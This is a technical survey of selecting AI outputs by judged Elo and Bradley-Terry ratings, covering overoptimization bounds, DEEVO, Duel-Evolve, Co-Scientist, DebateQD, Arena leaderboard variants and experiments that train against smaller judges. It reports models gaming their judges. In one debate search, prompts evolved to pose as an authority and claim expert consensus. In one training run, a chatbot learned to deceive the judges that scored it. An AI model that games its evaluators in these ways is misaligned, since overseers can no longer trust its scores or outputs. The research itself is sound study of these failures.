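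For the KL limit, the proof starts from a rule that picks responses independently of their gold scores, so its average gain is zero. Because gold scores are normally distributed, raising the average by g requires a KL divergence of at least g²/(2σ²). A KL divergence of at most K therefore limits the gain to σ√(2K).

The data limit follows from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the verdicts carry no information about the rest, so choosing one of the rest has an expected gain of zero. The selection rule can therefore do no better than choose the best of the prompt's candidates that were compared. There are at most about 2pM of these, and the best of that many normal draws has an expected lead of at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

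Aouad and colleagues also construct a method that takes about √(2M) responses, compares every pair once, and scores each response by the fraction of its comparisons that it wins. If verdicts are noisy and follow the Bradley-Terry model, the method still comes arbitrarily close to finding the best response as the number of responses grows. When K and M are both large, its gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound.

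The data limit grows slowly. With σ = 1 and p = 1, it rises from 3.77 for 600 comparisons to 5.16 for 300,000, an increase of 37% for 500 times as much data. Aouad and colleagues advise letting K grow in step with log(pM) and warn that a larger K risks overoptimization. In their theory, though, an excessive K brings no further gain but does no harm, because the ideal score is a response's expected quality given all the verdicts, which already corrects for luck. Quality can fall only if the scores used don't make that correction.

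To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena data, generated 600 responses to each, and paired them into 300 comparisons per prompt. They raised M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. For each proxy, they selected from responses to 128 new prompts, increased n up to 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold score at any n. They then fitted a straight line in √log M to the peaks of ten proxies of each size.

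With noiseless labels the fit was close, with R², the share of the variation that the line explains, at 0.992 for the 0.6B proxies, 0.989 for 1.7B and 0.972 for 4B. R² barely changed when they replaced best-of-n with an idealised form of reinforcement learning. They also drew noisy labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed about a third of the verdicts. R² then ranged from 0.947 to 0.963 for the two smaller sizes, below the 97% to 99% in the paper's abstract. They did not run the 4B proxies with noisy labels.

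These results rule out much faster growth. For the 0.6B proxies without noise, a line in √M had an R² of only 0.803, and a line in M 0.571. The results distinguish less clearly between √log M and log M. At 0.6B, a line in log M fit as well as one in √log M (0.990 without noise, and 0.954 against 0.951 with noise), and the statistical tests did not separate the two. Log M only doubles between M = 600 and M = 300,000, and over that range √log M is almost linear in log M. The tests did favour √log M for the larger proxies with noiseless labels. The difference hardly matters to a developer yet, because under both formulas each further gain takes several times as much data.

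The experiments also differed from the situation the theory describes. None of the responses in the final test had appeared in a comparison, so by the counting argument, choosing among them should bring no gain. Choosing with the proxies still brought a gain, because a network can apply what it has learned to new text. The theory represents this only through p, the overlap between the candidates for different prompts. The gold scores were also not quite normally distributed. All four prompts the researchers examined had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones.

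### What carries over to a rating table

Aouad and colleagues prove an upper bound on what M verdicts can achieve. Under their assumptions, the bound holds however the verdicts are used, so it applies to an Elo table as well as a reward model. The Elo table fits the theory better, because the default rating of an unplayed draft matches the expected gain of zero that the proof assigns to a response without comparisons. Their construction also compares every pair equally often, so its scores rank responses in the same order as Bradley-Terry scores would.

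One of those assumptions is that the choice of pairs does not depend on the candidates' gold scores. Many tournaments violate it by using earlier verdicts to choose later matches. *AutoSG* pairs programs with similar ratings and skips matches that look one-sided. *PrefPO* (2026), a method for improving prompts, tests a version that always compares the two top-rated prompts and rewrites the loser. A prompt that wins its first match and loses its second, both against new prompts, ends just below the default rating and may never be compared again, even if the loss was bad luck. Even so, the researchers noticed no difference in performance between this version and one that chooses pairs at random.

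Choosing pairs this way probably does not raise the limit in a fixed pool. Earlier verdicts carry no information about a draft that has not yet been judged, so M matches still involve at most 2M drafts that the system chose blindly. But a tournament can get closer to the limit. With a noiseless judge, 300,000 matches are enough for a knockout among 300,001 drafts, whose winner is about 4.6 standard deviations above average. If the system compares every pair instead, the same number of matches covers only 774 drafts, the best of which is about 3.2 standard deviations above average.

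The counting argument doesn't apply to evolutionary search, because each new candidate descends from an earlier winner and is likely to be better than average before its first match. Suppose each generation consists of ten rewrites of the last winner, and their quality and judge error vary around the parent's as much as they did among the thousand drafts. After ten generations, quality has risen by about 10.9, compared with 1.77 for the best of 100 unrelated drafts. The part of the rating that comes from judge error has risen by 5.4. Estimation error doesn't accumulate, since each new draft gets its own matches. Descendants can also inherit the irresistible phrase, so it needs to appear only once in a lineage.

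The theorem also assumes that the judge's verdicts come from the gold scores. If we reinterpret those scores as the judge's own latent preferences, the theorem limits how well selection can satisfy the judge, but it does not determine what happens to true quality. If quality and judge error are both normal, as in the thousand drafts, quality rises along with the judge's satisfaction. But if the judge cannot resist a certain phrase, quality can fall even while all the theorem's assumptions about the verdicts hold.

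The decline that Gao and colleagues measured does not carry over to Elo ratings from judged matches. If they had let the gold model judge matches among the n responses and kept the one with the highest Elo rating, there would have been no judge error or extrapolation error. Estimation error would have made the gain smaller, but with the same number of matches for each response, there would be little reason for quality to fall as n grew. This method would have needed many more verdicts, because finding the best of 60,000 responses to one prompt takes at least 59,999 matches, while a trained proxy can score them all without any further verdicts. The curves are therefore not evidence that selecting by judged Elo must eventually lower quality, because the decline depends on extrapolation error, which a rating table doesn't have.

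That leaves judge error, where the case rests on an argument rather than a theorem. Wahi points out that an optimizer can exploit an evaluator's mistake if it can reach candidates that benefit from it, whether it works by training, selection or rewriting prompts. Removing the separate reward model does not by itself prevent this. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, study methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, and according to Aouad and colleagues they found the same rise and fall. But those methods still generalise through a network, so they also have extrapolation error, which makes the result weaker evidence about a table of ratings. A direct test would run judged tournaments of increasing size and grade the winners by a standard that the judge does not share.

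## Systems that select candidates by judged ratings

Several systems use judged ratings to guide a search, and some of their developers have checked the results against known answers. These experiments show what such selection achieves in practice and how much depends on the judge, though none of them is the direct test just described.

### What the systems rate and how

DEEVO rates prompts from very few matches, each of which is a debate about two prompts' outputs. Nair and colleagues' experiments started with ten prompts and ran for five generations, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as author, debater and judge. Each generation has five debates, one for each pair of prompts, and each debate concerns a single input. Two copies of the model each defend one output, with an opening statement and three rounds of rebuttal. A final call to the model then picks the winner.

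A prompt therefore plays at most five matches. If K is 32, winning all five against opponents rated 1000 would raise its rating to only about 1073, and if coin flips decided the matches, it would win all five one time in 32. The ratings can't help choose which new prompts fill their quota, because none of them has played yet.

Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DUEL-EVOLVE*, rate answers instead of prompts. Their system works on one question at a time. A language model writes a batch of answers and then judges them itself. It compares each pair twice, with the order swapped, and the system discards the comparison if the verdict changes. After each round, the system refits every answer's score to all the verdicts so far, by finding the values of θ that maximise

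Σ log σ(θ_w − θ_l) − Σ θ_i² / (2v)

The first sum is over matches, where w is the winner and l is the loser, and is the negative of the pairwise logistic loss. The second sum is over answers and is a penalty like the one Kargi and Salinas use. The penalty is stronger when the constant v is small.

The fit also estimates how uncertain each score is. To choose the next matches, Duel-Evolve draws a random value for each answer from the range of scores that are plausible given the verdicts, then pairs the answers with the highest draws. This method, called Thompson sampling, gives most matches to answers that could still be the best. Similar draws help choose the parents of the next batch, and on maths problems Duel-Evolve also gives the model each parent's fitted score as it writes. The system returns the answer with the highest fitted score. Duel-Evolve should have much less estimation error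 than DEEVO, because it fits all the matches together and uses them where they are most useful.

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that rates research hypotheses. The system consists of several agents, which are copies of the language model Gemini 2.0 with different instructions. One agent runs an Elo tournament in which every new hypothesis starts at 1200. It compares top-ranked hypotheses through simulated scientific debates and lower-ranked ones in a single step. Another agent writes new hypotheses based on the top-ranked ones. A third summarises the criticisms that recur in reviews and debates, and the system adds this summary to the other agents' instructions, so both the judge's verdicts and its reasons influence new hypotheses.

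REvolve, a 2024 system by Hazra and colleagues, uses human judges. According to Nair and colleagues, it evolves reward functions for reinforcement learning and uses Elo to turn the judges' pairwise choices into a fitness score. The search therefore produces a new proxy, which reinforcement learning then maximises. Human judges avoid the particular biases of language models but have their own.

The last system, DebateQD, rates debating strategies. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) introduces it to compare two goals, persuading the judge and leading the judge to the truth. Two copies of a language model debate questions about a story that the judge, a third copy, cannot read. The debate design and the squared-error fit of the ratings both follow Khan and colleagues. Each strategy is a short prompt, such as an instruction to use logical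 deduction or to invent data. The system starts with 35 strategies in seven families and, in each of 20 generations, replaces the lower-rated half of each family with variants of the higher-rated half.

| System | Candidates | Judge | Fitting method | What the rating decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEEVO | Prompts | Language model, after a debate | Elo update after each match | Which older prompts survive, and the final choice |
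| Duel-Evolve | Answers to one question | The model that wrote them | Bradley-Terry fit to all matches, with a penalty | Matches, parents and the final answer |
| Co-Scientist | Research hypotheses | Gemini 2.0, often after a debate | Elo tournament | Which hypotheses to develop, and the order scientists see |
| REvolve | Reward functions | People | Elo | Fitness in the evolutionary search |
| DebateQD (persuasion) | Debating strategies | Language model that has not read the story | Squared-error fit on the Elo scale | Which half of each family survives |

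### What "reward-free" means

Karlekar and colleagues call their method reward-free, and Nair and colleagues say that DEEVO bypasses a reward model. Both are right that their systems train no separate scoring network, which avoids extrapolation error and the need to collect comparisons in advance.

Duel-Evolve is "reward-free" only in the sense that its scores don't come from outside the language model. It still fits a reward, by minimising the reward-model loss with a penalty added, and then searches for the answer with the highest score. Karlekar and colleagues describe the combined verdicts as "an implicit surrogate" for the unknown quality they want to maximise.

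DEEVO also learns its fitness function, one match at a time. Nair and colleagues call Elo a fitness proxy and write that the debates serve as a fitness function, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that DEEVO bypasses one. They also cite REvolve as an inspiration, along with two systems that use Elo to produce rewards for reinforcement learning. If a rating can serve as the reward in those systems, it has much the same role in DEEVO, where it is used to select which prompts survive.

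Duel-Evolve's claim to need no hand-made scoring function is also doubtful for programming problems. The judge's instructions list seven criteria in order of priority, starting with whether the program runs, and include a table of acceptable running times. The judge also sees how each program did on the problem's public tests. The designers' view of a good program therefore shapes the verdicts, and through them the fitted scores, even though none of this is a numerical formula.

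The model also generalises to some extent when it writes new answers. Karlekar and colleagues expect it to infer from the parents and their scores what makes an answer good, and to extrapolate towards better ones. A reward model extrapolates in a similar way. However, when Duel-Evolve's model extrapolates wrongly, it writes a bad answer that a competent judge will reject, whereas a reward model's error can give a bad answer a high score with no further check.

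Developers commonly train chatbots with RLHF, so a chatbot acting as a judge may have learned some of its preferences from a reward model. In that case, a reward model still influences the search indirectly, even if the search itself no longer uses one.

Gottweis and colleagues make the more limited claim that Elo is "not the direct optimization target" of Co-Scientist and that ratings rise because of feedback between the agents. This is true in the sense that no network is trained to raise the ratings. But the system builds new hypotheses from the top-rated ones and passes on criticisms from its debates, so the search still favours whatever the judge prefers, which can raise ratings even if no agent is designed to raise them.

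A system can search by comparison without fitting a score to maximise. Karlekar and colleagues compare their system with Feedback Descent, which keeps one current best answer and tries to improve on it through pairwise comparisons. Judge error still affects this design, because a judge who prefers long letters will keep replacing the current letter with a longer one.

### Why a rising rating proves little

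The average and maximum ratings of DEEVO's prompts tend to rise over the five generations on customer-service conversations. Nair and colleagues interpret this as improvement in the prompts. But replacing low-rated candidates by itself raises a pool's average, and the maximum would rise even if coin flips replaced the judge's decisions.

Suppose ten prompts start at 1000, K is 32, and a coin flip decides each match. After one round, the five winners have 1016. If they play another round with five new prompts at 1000, the top rating ends above 1030 more than 99% of the time. The prompts have not improved, and the top rating rises only because lucky winners are kept for the next round.

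The strategies that Reedi and colleagues print show a similar effect in a real search. One strategy in the deception family, "You try to manipulate", survived without any change for at least 15 generations. Its wording stayed the same, but its rating rose by 142 points:

| Generation | "You try to manipulate" | Best of the five strategies shown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 485 | 485 |
| 5 | 586 | 623 |
| 10 | 622 | 622 |
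| 15 | 628 | 645 |

The best rating in this family rose by 159 points over the 15 generations, but the best strategy finished only 17 points ahead of the original four-word prompt, enough to win about 52% of matches against it. Most of the rise therefore reflects changes in the rest of the pool. One probable cause is a family of deliberately inept strategies, in which the system removes the best half instead of the worst. As that family's ratings fell, the others could rise without improving. The result comes from one family in one run with noisy ratings, but it shows how an unchanged candidate can serve as a reference point.

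Co-Scientist's ratings are better evidence that the judge prefers later hypotheses. Gottweis and colleagues divided the hypotheses for each of 203 research goals into ten groups by when the system produced them. The best rating and the average of the ten best both rose from the earliest group to the latest. New hypotheses do not replace old ones, so early and late hypotheses compete in the same tournament. The groups are also the same size, so a late group does not have a higher maximum just because it contains more candidates.

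The rise in Elo ratings does not show that the later hypotheses are more likely to be true or useful. The system wrote many of them by revising earlier winners in response to the judge's criticisms, so we would expect the judge to rate them higher. Some of those criticisms probably identify real flaws, while others may reflect only the judge's taste, but revising in response to either kind raises the rating. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge in a figure caption that Elo here is an automatic evaluation without independent ground truth.

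They also tested 15 goals set by biomedical experts, and entered the experts' best guesses and other language models' answers in the tournaments. Co-Scientist eventually overtook them all, and its ratings showed no sign of levelling off. Including outside answers makes this a better comparison than one limited to Co-Scientist's own output, but Co-Scientist's judge still decides the matches. The continued rise is also hard to interpret, because Elo has no upper limit. A search that steadily added some feature that raised its win rate with the judge could keep raising its ratings long after quality had stopped improving.

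A plateau in ratings is equally ambiguous. Reedi's thesis on the same debate experiments, *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, reports that gains in rating levelled off in the last five generations and suggests that the strategies were approaching an optimum. Ratings would also level off if every strategy in the pool kept improving at the same pace.

### Results on problems with known answers

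DEEVO and Duel-Evolve both did well on problems whose answer keys were hidden from the judge. Nair and colleagues tested DEEVO on ABCD, a set of customer-service conversations with a clothing retailer, in which the model must balance the customer's wishes against company rules. The table gives the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with prompts from different methods. Each figure is an average over three runs, except perhaps the one for the variant with a simpler judge, which comes from a separate experiment.

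| Method | Accuracy on ABCD |
|---|---|
| DEEVO with debates | 83.7% |
| SPO, which selects prompts by pairwise comparison | 77.3% |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | 74.5% |
| DEEVO with a single-pass judge | 74.1% |
| Asking the model directly | 68.5% |
| PromptBreeder, another evolutionary method | 49.1% |

The most informative result is the 74.1% that DEEVO scored when one call to the model replaced the debate. This was 9.6 percentage points lower than with the debate, and no better than simply asking the model to reason step by step. Both versions used the same Elo formula, so the benefit of the search depended heavily on the judging. Better verdicts probably don't explain the whole difference, because DEEVO also uses the debate transcript when it combines two prompts. Without the debate, it has less information about what to keep.

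On a simpler task, deciding whether a list of directions leads back to the starting point, DEEVO had an F1 score of 97.0 out of 100 and SPO had 97.2. The top prompt's score on the test questions rose along with its Elo rating over the five generations. This is better evidence than a rising rating alone, because the judge didn't supply the test scores. But any two quantities that rise over five generations will be correlated, even if the rating can't pick out the better prompt within a generation.

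Nair and colleagues also report correlations between Elo and accuracy on ABCD of 0.137 for average Elo and 0.156 for maximum Elo. Squaring these correlations suggests that the ratings explain only about 2% of the variation in accuracy, which looks very weak for a score used to select prompts.

The figures are point-biserial correlations, which relate a number to a yes-or-no outcome, in this case presumably whether the model got each conversation right. Even a perfect rating cannot predict such outcomes well if the prompts differ little in accuracy. For example, if the prompts' true accuracies average 80%, the highest possible correlation is about 0.125 when their standard deviation is 5 percentage points and about 0.375 when it is 15. The reported values could therefore mean that Elo ranks the prompts almost perfectly or quite poorly. They indicate some association, but they don't measure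 how often the top-rated prompt is the best one.

Writing, roleplay and humanities questions had no answer key, so another language-model judge compared the outputs. It preferred DEEVO's to SPO's in 67% to 85% of comparisons, depending on the model and the type of question. Nair and colleagues swapped the order of the outputs to balance position bias, but this does not remove length bias. The winning prompt for writing tasks includes instructions to use strong hooks, vivid sensory details and memorable closing statements, which may improve the writing or may simply appeal to both judges. Nair and colleagues warn that models can develop their own evaluation criteria during the search and that this can make prompts drift from what a business needs.

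Duel-Evolve's gains are larger. On 150 multiple-choice maths problems from the MathBench dataset, Karlekar and colleagues used Gemma 3 4B, a small model, both to write answers and to judge them. Accuracy rose from 57% to 90% in ten generations and reached 94% by generation 64. After 150 generations and about 1,800 answers to each problem, it was still 94%, more than 20 points above any other method they tried.

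This is evidence against the view that selection by a flawed judge soon lowers quality. Accuracy did not fall even though the judge was asked which answer had the "most convincing" reasoning, not which was correct. Correct reasoning was probably more convincing on the whole in these problems. But average accuracy could stay stable even if wrong answers overtook correct ones on some problems, as long as the reverse happened on others.

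The result also combines the effect of the rating with the effect of rewriting the answers. A best-of-n version that used the same kind of comparisons without rewriting did only about as well as a majority vote among independent answers, so much of the gain came from rewriting. In that step, the model was instructed to look for mistakes in the parent answers and rework the problem, which can help even if the parents' scores are only roughly right.

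Karlekar and colleagues also tested Duel-Evolve on 99 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, using the larger Gemma 3 27B. It solved 37.4% of them, over 12 percentage points more than either of the other iterative methods. Best-of-n was competitive with those two methods here, so choosing among independent programs already helped considerably. Each problem has one to four public tests, and a program counts as correct only if it also passes every hidden test. The judge saw the public test results, so part of the information behind its verdicts came from a fixed rule.

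Karlekar and colleagues acknowledge that their method will amplify the judge's systematic biases, such as a preference for confidence over correctness, because its signal comes entirely from the model's own preferences. They expect the problem to be worse in summarising, dialogue and creative writing. Checking answers against a key is also least likely to reveal the problem in those tasks.

### Persuasion against truth

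The debate study directly tests what happens when a search rewards success with the judge instead of accuracy. Reedi and colleagues kept the debates the same and changed what the ratings measured. In the persuasion version, a strategy's rating rose when it won debates, whether its answer was right or wrong. Each strategy was used to argue for both the correct and the incorrect answer, speaking both first and second, so it could not do well just by getting the easier side. In the truth version, two strategies formed a team, and their joint rating rose when the judge chose the correct answer, so only this version used the answer key during the search.

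The result partly favours persuasion. Reedi and colleagues tested language models of three sizes, using 3, 5, 10 or 100 questions for the search and the same number of new questions for the final test. They compared the judge's accuracy on the two sets. In ten of the twelve combinations of model size and number of questions, accuracy dropped less from the search questions to the new ones for persuasion than for truth, counting a rise as a negative drop. The largest difference was 13.94 percentage points, for the smallest model with three questions. Persuasion also often matched or beat truth in accuracy on the new questions.

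Reedi and colleagues conclude that competition to persuade produces reasoning that carries over better to new questions. Part of the result may arise simply because a search that never sees the answer key can't overfit to it, so accuracy should be about the same on the questions used in the search and on new ones. If the system had chosen the surviving strategies at random, the expected drop would also have been zero. A small drop is therefore weak evidence of the strategies' quality, and accuracy on new questions is the more useful measure. With only three or five test questions, luck also has a large effect on that measure. With 100 questions, the drop was smaller for persuasion than for truth by 0.6 points for the smallest model and 3.2 for the largest, but larger by 1.6 points for the middle one.

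One run gives more direct evidence that persuasion ratings can track accuracy. With the smallest model and ten questions, the correlation between a strategy's persuasion rating and test accuracy was 0.892. But this figure covers all the families, apparently including the deliberately inept one. A rating can easily separate incoherent arguments from competent ones but still be a poor guide to which competent argument is best, and selection late in a search depends on this harder distinction.

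The same study shows that a debater can win over the judge without arguing well. In a run with 100 questions, strategies based on rationality led for most of the search, but the deception family overtook them in the last two generations. The deception prompts had grown from short instructions into longer ones that told the debater to pose as a leading authority and claim overwhelming agreement among experts. Reedi and colleagues say that persuasion should not be the only objective, because it can encourage deception.

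In a debate, each side can also point out the other's mistakes, a safeguard that many uses of a rating lack. When two equally persuasive debaters argue for opposite answers, the one defending the truth may have an advantage. In ordinary use, a developer selects the most persuasive answer and shows it to a reader without an opponent. A strategy that helps a judge in a balanced debate could mislead that reader, so the result does not show that maximising persuasion is safe when only one side speaks.

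### What experts and laboratory tests add

Co-Scientist's hypotheses have no answer key, so Gottweis and colleagues asked the experts who had set the goals to compare its output with that of three other language models on 11 of the 15 goals. The experts did not know which system produced each output. They preferred Co-Scientist overall and gave it average scores of 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Gottweis and colleagues note that these preferences appear to agree with the relative Elo ratings.

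The experts' preference was very slight, however. Co-Scientist's average rank was 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. Random rankings would give each system an average of 2.5, and with only 11 goals, chance alone would typically move that average by about 0.34 in either direction. Four language models also judged the systems on all 15 goals, and each preferred Co-Scientist. Two of them came from OpenAI, so Gemini favoring its own writing cannot be the whole explanation, but models from different companies may still share other biases.

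One test showed judge error within the system. An agent that reviews hypotheses gave already published ideas an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 when it could not search the literature and 2.38 when it could.

The laboratory results do not depend on any language model's judgement. Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Cancer specialists reviewed 30 top-ranked proposals and chose five drugs, three of which inhibited the growth of leukaemia cells. The system then proposed drugs for which it had found no earlier evidence that they worked against this disease, and experts chose three from the top of the list. One of these, KIRA6, inhibited several leukaemia cell lines. In the most sensitive line, it was effective at about one-eighteenth of the concentration needed in the non-leukaemia comparison cells. In a separate study of liver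 scarring, Co-Scientist proposed drugs aimed at three new targets, and the drugs for two of them reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells.

These results show that some of the top-ranked hypotheses were worth testing, although a drug that works in cells may not work in patients. They can't show how much the Elo ranking contributed. Experts chose which top-ranked candidates to test, so their judgement may explain part of the success. The researchers also did not test low-ranked drugs for comparison. If those drugs had inhibited the cells just as often, the ranking would not have helped to pick out useful hypotheses.

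## Measured gaps between judged scores and quality

To measure how far a candidate's rating exceeds its quality, researchers need a judged score that someone has raised and a check that does not depend on the same judge. Developers have raised such scores on a public leaderboard, in controlled experiments and in a released chatbot, but the independent check is much better in some of these cases than in others.

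### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) shows visitors two anonymous answers to their question and asks which is better. It first scored models with Elo updates and later switched to fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the votes. Developers can test unreleased models privately, and the site publishes scores only for models that the public can use. A developer can therefore do best-of-n selection on whole models by entering several variants and releasing the one that scores highest in visitors' votes.

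Voters may really prefer the winning variant, but part of its lead is likely to be estimation error.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of two million matches among 243 models. They found 27 private variants from Meta in March 2025, just before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google between January and March. Meta had 43 if variants on Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images are included. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

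To see how much scores vary by chance, Singh and colleagues entered one Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about ±20 points. If those are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. The best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That 38-point gap is a little over two standard errors of the difference, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version.

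The paper's larger estimates come from a simulation and are inconsistent with each other. The gain from testing 10 variants is given as about 100 points in a summary box, but the gain from testing 20 is given as about 50 in the main text. If scores are normally distributed, the first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points among the variants, and the second requires only about 27.

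LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects to the simulation. It points out that the result depends on a variance that the researchers chose arbitrarily, and puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is plausible for luck alone. After 3,000 votes in even matches, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 such scores would be about 14 points too high on average, or somewhat less if some votes are ties. The response also says that the difference between the two identical models is ordinary noise because their intervals overlap. Singh and colleagues would agree, but they argue that a developer who can choose which score to publish benefits from that noise.

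The operators also say that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. They promised that if a developer tested more than 10 variants in parallel, they would label its model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 votes cast after its release. If the fit pools old and new votes, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would reduce an 11-point bias to about 7, and making it negligible would take many more.

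The two sides also disagree about whether access to testing was fair. Singh and colleagues say that only a few favoured companies knew they could test many variants. The operators reply that they published their testing policy in March 2024, that any developer may submit variants if there is capacity, and that they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. Unequal access would affect which companies benefited, but not how the bias arises.

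Private testing therefore demonstrates estimation error, but it can't reveal judge error, because the same public chooses the winning variant and supplies its final score. The operators argue that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. This is true if "better" means preferred by Arena's voters.

Developers whose models take part in Arena can collect visitors' questions. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues tested how much training on such data helps. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the share of the training data that came from Arena. They then measured how often a language-model judge preferred each copy's answers to those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site. As an outside check, the last column gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice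 test of knowledge.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise in win rate is worth about 200 Elo points, while accuracy on MMLU fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to Arena. But training can improve a model's answers to visitors' questions without improving its recall of facts, so the lower MMLU score does not prove that the judge was wrong to prefer the new answers. Arena's operators add that no humans voted in this experiment, so it does not measure the gain on the real leaderboard.

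### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. In the announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Llama 4*, Meta advertised an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". This was not the version people could download. It ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

The operators then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's matches. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. The released version came 32nd when they tested it. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark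 rankings* notes that it ranked below several older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A difference of 30 places is probably too large to be luck, given that only four models separated Cohere's identical entries, so voters do seem to have preferred the experimental version. Both ranks come from the same voters, however, so the drop shows a difference between two models, not between a model's score and its quality. The style of the answers suggests judge error, since emoticons rarely make an answer more correct, and Arena provides style-adjusted scores because voters respond to features like these. But nobody in this episode measured whether the experimental version's answers were less accurate or useful than the released version's. It is also unclear how much of the experimental version's rank came from picking the best of many private variants and how much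 from tuning one of them to please voters.

### Training against a smaller judge

Controlled experiments can separate judged scores from quality by training a chatbot to satisfy one judge and having a second judge, not directly used in the training, grade the results.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. It scored about 164,000 examples from 0 to 9, and smaller judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to imitate those scores. The researchers then trained three chatbots by reinforcement learning for up to 1,200 steps, using a small judge's score as the reward. During training, the gold judge and the small judge both graded the chatbots' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

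When the small judges gave a score without reasoning first, most chatbots eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them. The gold judge's scores rose at first and then fell, and by the end of training every chatbot showed a severe gap between the two judges' scores. With larger judges, the fall generally came later and after a higher peak, but it still happened with the 14-billion-parameter judge. That judge had agreed closely with the gold judge on ordinary answers, scoring 88 out of 100 for agreement.

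Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairwise comparisons. The chatbot wrote several answers to each prompt, a small judge compared every pair, and each answer's reward was its share of wins. A Bradley-Terry fit to the same comparisons would rank the answers in the same order, so training on this reward is close to training on a judged Elo rating. The small judge that did not reason agreed with the gold judge on 90.0% of test pairs. But during training, the small judge's preference for the chatbot again rose while the gold judge's fell.

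This result is evidence against the claim that judged ratings avoid the problems of reward models. The gap appeared even though the judge compared every new answer directly, with no table of old scores to go out of date. The small judge had learned from ordinary answers and misjudged unusual ones. In an Elo table built from its verdicts, this would count as judge error. The experiment does not show how quickly the same gap would appear with people, or with a large judge that had not been trained on a narrow set of examples.

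When the small judges wrote out their reasoning before scoring, the gold judge's scores rose along with the training judge's, with no gap between the two. But when the researchers read the highest-scoring chatbot's answers, they found that it had learned to deceive judges instead of answering well. It also scored highly on a popular benchmark that used a different language model as judge.

Both judges had therefore made the same error. This run would have counted as a success under Gao and colleagues' design, in which a gold model is used as the measure of true quality. A second judge can reveal a gap only if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses.

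### Elo ratings from two judges

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) fitted separate Bradley-Terry ratings to the training judge's and gold judge's verdicts on creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter language model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story in each pair had more votes. It was right for 79% of new pairs. Smaller judges learned from its verdicts.

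At each step, a writing model produced two stories for each prompt and a small judge compared them in both orders. The researchers used the preferred story to train the model with DPO, and discarded the pair if the verdicts cancelled out. Every ten steps they saved a sample of the model's stories, which the judges compared with samples from other points in training.

The clearest decline came when the writing model and the judge both had 4 billion parameters and the judge reasoned before its verdict. The gold rating peaked at 803 and ended at 501. On the Elo scale, a gap of 302 points means the gold judge would prefer a story from the peak to one from the end about 85% of the time. A writing model trained with an earlier version of the same judge, which had not yet learned from the gold verdicts, finished slightly higher, at 542.

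Across eight matched settings, gold ratings fell from their peak by an average of 130 points with reasoning judges and 60 points with judges that gave only a verdict. Some of this fall is due to the winner's curse. Each peak is the highest of about 47 noisy ratings, so the last rating would tend to be lower even if the stories had stopped changing. This effect is much too small to explain a fall of 302 points, but it may explain much of the average fall of 60.

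In some runs, the gold rating did not decline. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the 4-billion-parameter writing model reached its highest gold rating at the last recorded step, whether or not the judge reasoned. In another test, weakening the term that keeps the writing model close to its starting point raised the peak gold rating from 357 at the strongest setting to 1122 at the weakest, so more optimisation was still helping. These runs covered at most about 460 steps, and the rating could have declined later.

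The judges that reasoned were more accurate on ordinary pairs of stories, but in seven of the eight settings they led to a lower peak than the judges that did not. One partly trained judge with 79.2% accuracy also produced a better writing model than a later version of itself with 82.3%. Accuracy on ordinary pairs is therefore a poor guide to how a judge will perform under selection. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning judges did better, but the two studies may be compatible. Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges helped only after learning to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. Those trained by reinforcement learning alone, as Raychev and colleagues' judges were, produced the usual decline.

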